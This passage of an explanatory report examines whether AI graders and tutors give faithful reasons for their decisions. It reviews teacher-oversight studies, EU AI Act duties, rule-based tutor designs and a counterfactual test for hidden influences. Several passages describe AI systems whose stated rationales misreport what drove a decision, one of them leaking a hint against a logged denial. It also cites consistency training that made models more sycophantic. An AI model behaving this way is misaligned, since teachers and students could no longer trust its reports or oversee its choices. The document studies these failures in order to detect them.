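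In every row of the table, explanations led people to accept more right answers, but they clearly helped people catch more errors only with the LSAT. (The figures for the full reasoning text don't support the paper's claim that such text makes people accept more wrong answers.) The for-and-against arguments may also have helped people catch errors, but the gap of 7 percentage points could easily be chance, since each figure for errors caught in that experiment comes from about 100 judgements.

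One likely reason for the difference is what the explanations covered. For the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 was prompted to explain each of the four options in a sentence or two and give its confidence in each, so a student who doubted its choice could read about the other three. For the visual puzzles, the model was prompted to give the logic behind its best choice, and Palod and colleagues' experiment deliberately used a one-sided argument for the answer. A one-sided argument gives the reader more reasons to agree whether or not the answer is right.

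It also matters whether the reader can check the explanation. A student can test each step of an explanation for an LSAT question against the text, because the question contains everything needed to solve it, but can't verify a figure for Brazil's population by reasoning alone. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites an argument by Fok and Weld that explanations help only when they let people verify the AI's output, and that most tasks don't allow this. Teachers in that study compensated by applying their own standards. For example, one checked each AI-written exam question against the textbook.

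*Think Before You Accept* (2026) found a related pattern among student writers, who had to justify accepting or rejecting flawed AI suggestions. Students who rejected a suggestion with faulty logic mostly identified the fault. Those who rejected one containing a fabrication focused less on whether the claim was true. Students who accepted flawed suggestions usually gave brief, vague justifications, and some repeated the AI's own reasons.

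These experiments differ in too many ways to show which factor matters most. Cohen and colleagues changed the task, the model and the style of explanation between their studies, and they say they can't separate the effects. A verdict of "effective" or "not effective" also differs from a choice among four options, because anyone who rejects a wrong verdict is left with the right one.

The findings suggest that an AI grader should give reasons a teacher can check against the student's work. If the reason is "no common denominator", the teacher can look for one, but "shows limited understanding" gives the teacher little to look for.

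An AI's written justification may be more useful to software than to a reader. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) examined models that labelled classroom talk and justified each label. Justifications of wrong labels tended to be wordier and more hedged than those of right labels, which pointed to something observable in the talk. A program could use these differences to predict which labels were wrong and send them to a person. This works as long as the style of the justifications varies with correctness, even if they don't faithfully describe how the model chose its labels.

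### What practising teachers do

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports the largest experiment with practising teachers. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise, a list of which of its five answers were right, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, with no reasons for the grade. They randomly attributed the grade to a colleague or an AI. The fair grade was 8 for the teachers whose list showed four right answers, and 2 for those whose list showed only one.

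When the proposed grade of 5 was too harsh, teachers' own grades differed from the fair grade by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had proposed the 5, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.30 points, or 22% of the average error with the colleague's grade. When the 5 was too generous, it made no significant difference whether teachers thought a colleague or an AI had proposed it.

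Teachers rated the AI as less able and less fair than the colleague, yet they corrected its harsh grade less than the colleague's. The paper attributes most of this effect to teachers seeing the AI as more able, which is hard to reconcile with those ratings. The pattern may also be relevant to Chen and colleagues' results, since three-quarters of the AI errors in their experiment were also too harsh.

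This was an unusually easy check because the list almost gave teachers the right grade. Goulas and colleagues suggest that future experiments vary the AI's explanation to test whether a clearer rationale makes teachers look more closely.

*How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, an experiment listed on the American social science registry, was planned for September to November 2025. Schoolteachers would grade short pieces of student work, some of them shown with an AI grade and a one-sentence rationale. The main outcome is the grade the teacher then gives. The registry entry reports no findings.

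Other studies with teachers mostly measure whether they like the explanations. Among the 41 chemistry teachers in *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers’ Trust and Acceptance*, those who understood an AI's explanations better also trusted its recommendations more and were more willing to accept them. The teachers found explanations based on chemistry teaching easier to understand than those based on data. Greater acceptance is an improvement only if the recommendations are good, and a correlation between understanding and trust can't show whether they are.

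Claire Labs' *The impact of GenAI explanations on educators’ grading and feedback practices*, a help page for a software product, summarises an experiment in which educators wrote better feedback and were more satisfied with AI-written explanations of grades than with highlighted words or no AI. The explanations did not make their grading significantly more accurate.

Teachers often value an AI's comments while rejecting its scores. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) found that many secondary teachers ignored or adjusted the AI's scores, which they found inconsistent with their rubrics, but used its comments to help students see misconceptions and revise their work. However, 18% of teachers called the comments incorrect or misleading. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) reported the same result from a pilot with 20 teachers, where teachers had to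 step in when comments and grades disagreed.

This is a sensible way to use comments as feedback, because teachers can check them against the student's work. But these teachers were not treating the comments as explanations of the scores. If a comment gave the basis for a score, a teacher who thought the score was wrong would have some reason to doubt the comment too.

Teachers may also check an AI's work less in practice than in an experiment. Teaching assistants in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reported that they made their own judgement first and used the AI as a second opinion, but one said, "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something." In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people reviewing an AI's annotations corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and when they had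 a more favourable attitude to AI.

A teacher with 120 essays to mark has good reason to avoid extra work. British universities and colleges faced this problem when they tested AI marking with the education technology body Jisc. Every institution had to keep a person in charge of the marks, and Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) reports that this oversight might cancel out the time saved in the long run.

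Records of how teachers edit AI feedback could show how much they check it. Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, collected 1,349 pieces of AI feedback along with the versions that 117 teachers edited. These edits are good evidence of what teachers object to, but an unedited comment is harder to interpret because the teacher may have checked it and agreed, or may not have read it.

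### Can a teacher spot a false rationale?

These studies tested whether people catch wrong decisions. None tested whether teachers notice when a rationale misreports the basis of a decision, which is a different skill. In the fractions example, a teacher can confirm from the student's working that the student "added straight across", but not whether the tutor asked its question because of that diagnosis or because of the standing instruction.

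Evidence from other readers suggests that teachers would find it hard to tell whether an explanation reflects the AI's actual reasoning. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the full reasoning texts. The one-sided arguments could not have played any part in producing the answers, because a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote them after DeepSeek-R1 had answered. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning texts itself before answering, though they too may have been unfaithful.

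Palod and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Sharma and colleagues, in which people who saw only unfaithful explanations rated the answers just as trustworthy as people who saw only genuine ones did. A teacher reading a log also normally sees only one kind of explanation.

Models are known to leave some influences out of their rationales, and researchers could test directly whether teachers notice. They could collect marks that changed when only the student's background changed, keep the rationales that don't mention that background, and mix them with rationales for marks that stayed the same. Teachers would then say which rationales accounted for the mark. Their subject knowledge would help them find mistakes about the student's work, but it wouldn't obviously help them tell the two sets apart.

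### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on educational uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Its list covers systems that decide admissions or assign students to institutions, evaluate learning outcomes (including to steer a student's learning), assess what level of education a person should receive, or detect cheating in tests. This would include most AI graders and a tutor that assesses students to choose their next task, but not a tool that only drafts lesson plans. The Act also exempts some systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task. Its duties therefore do not reach all educational AI, although Kieser and colleagues write that they do.

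Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and a school that uses one must assign oversight to someone with the training and authority to do it. The design must let the overseer interpret the system's output, override it, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. A student can ask the school for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision based on the output if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

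Under the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, the duties for these uses were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so a school needs to check the amended timetable before relying on the original date.

The explanation a student can request must cover both the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A rationale such as "no common denominator" may supply one of those elements, but it leaves out whether the AI set the mark by itself and whether a teacher looked at the student's work before approving the mark.

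## Which designs make a decision's basis easier to check?

Reading a log entry can't establish the real basis of a decision, so developers have to build the tutor in a way that makes the basis checkable, or someone has to run an experiment on it. If a tutor writes its reason and its question in one response, nothing in the log would reveal a false reason. EDF's separate stages help a researcher find where a mistake began, but a language model still makes the choice at most stages and could write a matching reason for a choice it made on other grounds.

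### Rules that choose the teaching move

One solution is to have explicit rules choose the teaching move and use the language model only to word it. *From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration* (Kadir, 2026) describes a maths tutor that works this way. The tutor is called ES-LLMs, short for "Ensemble of Specialized LLMs", but its specialists are sets of rules. For example, the specialist ScaffoldBot proposes hints, and another, EthicsBot, limits them. A program called the orchestrator applies a fixed order of priority, so EthicsBot's decisions override ScaffoldBot's.

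Suppose a student opens 2/3 + 3/4 and asks for help without trying it. ScaffoldBot proposes a full hint. Because the student has made no attempts, EthicsBot's rule issues DENY_HINT, which cancels the hint. GPT-4o-mini then receives this decision, some details of the student's progress, and instructions to write one reply without changing the decision. In Kadir's example, the reply begins "I need to see you try first", and the screen shows a "HINT DENIED" badge.

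If the logged reason for withholding a hint is "no attempt yet", a developer could check it against the stored count of attempts. The developer could also change the count from 0 to 1 and confirm that the rule no longer blocks the hint. The logged reason is faithful by design, as it was in the older rule-based tutors.

Some of the rules depend on a calculation. ES-LLMs estimates the probability that a student has mastered a skill with Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method from the 1990s. After a correct answer, the standard calculation has two steps:

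**p₁ = p₀ × (1 − s) / [p₀ × (1 − s) + (1 − p₀) × g]**

**new estimate = p₁ + (1 − p₁) × t**

Here *p₀* is the old estimate, *s* is the chance that a student who has mastered the skill answers incorrectly, *g* is the chance that one who hasn't guesses correctly, and *t* is the chance of learning the skill from this attempt. With invented values of 0.80, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.10, a correct answer makes *p₁* 0.72 / 0.76, or 0.947, and the new estimate 0.953. ES-LLMs moves on to the next problem when the estimate is above 0.95, so this student would move on. After a wrong answer, the estimate would have dropped to 0.40.

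A teacher who doubts the decision can redo the calculation and see how sensitive it is to the assumed chance of guessing. If that chance were 0.25 instead of 0.20, the new estimate would be 0.942 and the rule would not apply. "Mastery above 0.95" would faithfully explain why the tutor moved the student on, but the student might not have mastered the skill.

### How well the rules taught

Kadir compared ES-LLMs with a tutor in which GPT-4o-mini chose and worded everything from a single prompt. Both tutors taught simulated students of four types, from struggling to high-achieving, in 2,400 simulations:

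| | ES-LLMs | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Kept to the teaching rules | 100% | 62.4% |
| Hints per dialogue | 0.44 | 6.8 |
| Gain in estimated mastery | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Gain per hint ("hint efficiency") | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The 100% confirms that the software works, since a program that enforces a rule should never break it. The 3.3-fold advantage in hint efficiency is harder to interpret, because a ratio of this kind favours a tutor that gives few hints. (Dividing the average gain by the average number of hints would give ES-LLMs 0.91, so the published 0.33 must come from some other calculation, and it may depend on how Kadir treated dialogues with no hints.)

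The simulated students gained more mastery from the single-prompt tutor. Kadir calls this a "Mastery Gain Paradox" and argues that the tutor inflated short-term performance by helping too much. That may well be true of real students, but the simulation can't establish it without a later test in which the students get no help.

Six educators and education researchers also read 24 pairs of dialogues without knowing which tutor had produced each one. They preferred ES-LLMs in 91.7% of 144 comparisons, and six language models acting as judges preferred it in 79.2%. The experts liked how it withheld answers from students who kept typing "idk". They rated it 4.67 out of 5 for trust and explainability, compared with 2.80 for the other tutor. Those ratings measure how explainable the dialogues seemed, while the evidence that the reasons are faithful comes from how the tutor works.

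No human learners have used ES-LLMs in a trial. Kadir says such trials are needed to establish whether ES-LLMs teaches effectively, and that a better-prompted comparison tutor might have changed the results.

### What the rules leave opaque

The rules in ES-LLMs work on structured data, such as whether an answer was right and how many hints the student has had. They can't use a written explanation, such as "I thought the bottom number was just how many there are altogether", until something turns it into data. A developer might have a language model label it "misunderstands denominators" and let a rule choose the tutor's next move from the label. The log would correctly show that the label triggered the rule, but the basis of the label would be as uncertain as that of any other judgement by a language model. Copa has the same weakness when its StrategyAgent labels what students are doing.

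Rules can also depend on doubtful inferences about the student, even when no language model makes those inferences. ES-LLMs infers students' emotions from patterns of errors, so a log might list "frustrated" as the reason for an encouraging message when the student was only typing carelessly.

A second gap is that the language model writes the message to the student, and it is only prompted not to change the decision. It could still write, "Have a go first, and remember to make the bottom numbers the same," which would give the student a hint even though the log would record DENY_HINT. To catch this, a researcher would have to compare the messages with the recorded moves. ES-LLMs can use fixed templates when the language model is unavailable, and using them all the time would close the gap but make the conversation less natural.

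Fixed rules also make a tutor less flexible. Some experts preferred the single-prompt tutor on trivial problems such as 3 + 0, where ES-LLMs gave more support than needed. A student might have a good reason to ask what "denominator" means before attempting a problem, but a simple attempt-before-hint rule would treat the question like any other request for help. Kadir tested the tutor only on single maths problems and warns that the findings may not apply to open-ended subjects, where language models have the most to offer.

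Kadir proposes sending easy problems straight to the language model and perhaps using reinforcement learning to refine the order in which the specialists act. Either change could improve the teaching, but some decisions would again come from a process that people can't read as a set of rules.

### Confining a model to one part of a score

Grading open-ended work requires judgement, but a grader's developers can limit how much each judgement affects the score. The Duolingo English Test, which universities use in admissions, takes this approach. Huang and colleagues describe a 2026 scoring report in which Madnani, Mulcaire and Cai say that scoring directly with deep learning "cedes both control and verifiability". The test therefore divides writing and speaking each into separate criteria, and each language-model feature can affect the score through only one criterion.

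Duolingo's *DET technical manual* (2025) gives an example of a feature for each writing criterion:

| Criterion | Example of a feature |
|---|---|
| Content | Similarity between the embeddings of the question and the response |
| Discourse coherence | A rating from 0 to 6 by a language model trained on experts' ratings |
| Vocabulary | Share of the words that are at an advanced level |
| Grammar | How deeply phrases nest inside each other, on average |

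According to Duolingo, another machine-learning model then combines the features into a score that imitates human scoring. The company doesn't publish the formula in the manual, but a simple invented one shows how this design helps. Suppose content and coherence each count for 30% of the score, and vocabulary and grammar for 20% each. An essay that gets a 2 for coherence and a 4 for everything else scores 3.4. To check whether poor coherence lowered the score, a developer can change the 2 to a 4 and see the score rise by 0.6 points to 4.0. The coherence model could never add more than 1.8 points (30% of 6), whatever it responded to.

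This calculation would show whether the reason was false because coherence had little weight, but not whether the coherence rating depended on something else, such as spelling or length. Huang and colleagues found that the rubric criteria did not work as separate controls in the base models they tested. Duolingo's model has had further training and may do better, but a feature's name doesn't establish what it measures. For example, the grammar feature in the table would reward a long, tangled sentence if its phrases were deeply nested, though it is only one of many features.

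Duolingo reports a correlation of 0.85 between its automated writing scores and human ratings, compared with 0.87 between two human ratings. The manual concludes from this that the scorer uses the same criteria as human raters and gives them the same weight. That doesn't follow, because a scorer can produce similar scores using different criteria or weights. Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers* (2026) is more careful and says that the AI doesn't judge writing as a human rater does. But it also says that the AI agreed with humans "about 85% of the time", which is probably a misreading of the correlation. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, not how often they match.

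Only Duolingo can change a feature and recalculate the score. According to the guide, test takers receive scores for whole skills such as writing, but none for coherence or grammar. A student who got 105 would therefore have no way to check why.

Separating a score into parts may make it somewhat less accurate. *Interpretability from the Ground Up* (2026) presents AnalyticScore, which first identifies features in a short written answer and then scores the answer from them. Over ten exam questions, its quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which measures agreement with human scores, was on average within 0.06 of the best uninterpretable scorer's. When people identified the same features, AnalyticScore's choices aligned well with theirs. This comparison partly checks how features are identified, a step that Duolingo's formula leaves open.

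### Training a model to match its own account

The designs so far limit what the language model decides. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training the model itself for self-consistency, so that what it says about its behaviour agrees with how it behaves on related inputs. Standard training scores each response separately, so it misses inconsistencies that appear only when responses are compared. For example, a tutor could earn full marks for writing "added straight across" and asking about 1/2 + 1/2, and full marks again for asking the same question after a completely different mistake.

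For a chain of thought, the method changes whatever the reasoning presented as decisive and runs the model again. The pair of responses scores 0 if the model behaves as its reasoning implied and −1 if it doesn't. One way to train on this score is to add it to the usual objective:

**objective = ordinary performance + λ × average consistency score**

Suppose the tutor fails the test in 30% of cases, so its average consistency score is −0.3. If λ is 2, this lowers its objective by 0.6, and training pushes the tutor to reduce that penalty.

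Developers can make a tutor's stated reasons match its behaviour in two ways. Suppose a tutor asks about 1/2 + 1/2 after every wrong answer, but its explanation says the question was based on a diagnosis of the student's mistake. Developers could correct the explanation, or they could keep it and make the tutor choose questions based on the diagnosis. Pres and colleagues discuss both approaches. The difference matters a lot to a school because only the second approach changes the teaching.

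The evidence for the proposal comes from earlier work on particular kinds of consistency. Pres and colleagues cite Damani and colleagues, who used an objective of this form to train models to state more accurately how likely they were to be right. They also cite Turpin and colleagues, who trained models to disclose biases picked up in reinforcement learning. Researchers have mostly used tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness to evaluate models, not to train them. A related method, which rewards statements that match a probe of the model's activations, has had some success with small models. None of this work involved tutors.

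Training on a test can also make the test less informative. A tutor that always wrote "the student needs support" and always gave the same hint would never contradict itself. Pres and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend combining the consistency score with rewards for helpful and specific answers. They write that consistency "does not, by itself, guarantee transparency or honesty", and cite an experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user. If people judge whether an explanation fits, the model may also learn to write persuasive explanations.

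Improvement on one measure of faithfulness may not carry over to another. When Sun, Wang and colleagues trained small models to pass one text-editing test of faithfulness, results on the others improved only somewhat more often than chance would predict. A developer who trains a tutor with one kind of altered input therefore needs to test it with a different kind, preferably with features that never appeared in training.

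### A check that a school or research team can run

A team can test a tutor's stated reason without seeing its internal workings or hidden reasoning. It needs to be able to change the input and repeat the decision:

1. Save everything the tutor received, including its instructions and learner model, and write down what should happen if the stated reason is true.
2. Repeat the original decision several times to see how much it varies by chance.
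3. Change the evidence that the reason cites and repeat.
4. Restore that evidence, change a feature that the reason doesn't mention, and repeat.
5. Change both and repeat.
6. Compare how often the decision and the reason changed.

For example, a team could test whether "added straight across" was the real reason the tutor asked about 1/2 + 1/2, or whether last month's note that the student "adds tops and bottoms" influenced the choice. The team would change the student's answer from 5/7 to 5/12, which comes from a different mistake. It would also replace the note with "forgets to simplify", rather than delete it, to keep the input format the same. If the diagnosis is the real reason, changing the answer should change the tutor's question, and changing the note should make no difference.

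The team runs each version 20 times. All the results here are invented:

| Student's answer | Note in the learner model | Log entry was "added straight across" | Tutor asked about 1/2 + 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/7 | Adds tops and bottoms | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| 5/12 | Adds tops and bottoms | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| 5/7 | Forgets to simplify | 20 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| 5/12 | Forgets to simplify | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

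The log entry follows the student's answer, as it should, but the question doesn't. With the old note in place, changing the answer lowered the number of questions about halves only from 18 to 16. If the answer had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 66% of the time.

Changing the note lowered the number from 18 to 9, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about 0.6% of the time. So the note influenced the question even though it wasn't in the log.

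The last two rows show why the team should also change both features. With the new note, changing the answer lowered the number from 9 to 2, a drop that would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Today's work influenced the question, but the old note was usually enough to produce the same question without it. A team that had changed only the answer would probably have concluded that the diagnosis had no effect.

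The developer could list the note in the log, or mask the note until the tutor has recorded its diagnosis, much as researchers masked the answer key to test a tutor's explanations. Either way, the team would need to rerun the check.

It is difficult to change one feature of a student's work without changing others. When Huang and colleagues had a language model add spelling mistakes to an essay, it also removed capital letters from the starts of sentences, which a grader might count as bad grammar. Their edits to cohesion were cleaner, removing phrases such as "First of all" and splitting long sentences into short ones while leaving the grammar and vocabulary of each sentence alone. In the fractions example, 5/12 and 5/7 come from different methods, but 5/12 also has the correct denominator. The team should therefore try several other wrong answers before attributing the result to the diagnosis.

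With twenty runs per version, the team can detect only large effects. It also has to choose which unmentioned features to test, ideally ones a teacher would object to the tutor using, such as an old note, the student's name or their first language. With a rule-based tutor, one run is enough to test each rule, so the team can focus the rest of its effort on the wording and on any labels that a language model supplies.

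A school that buys a tutor may not be able to edit the learner model, but it could create test accounts for invented students, give them different histories and enter the same answer in each. It should run these tests close together in time, because the provider may update the model between them.
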